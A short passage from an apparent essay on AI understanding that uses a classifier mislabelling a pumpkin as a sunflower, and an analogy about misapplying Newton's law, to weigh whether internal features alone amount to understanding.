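Even a successful result would not settle the dispute. On a model-based account, adequate features for pumpkins could count as partial understanding. But Chen and colleagues describe a common objection that information must also affect what a system does. Their example is someone whose brain contains Newton's law of gravitation but who regularly misapplies it. Many people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. The original classifier is similar, because it labels the pumpkin "sunflower" until someone replaces its last layer.
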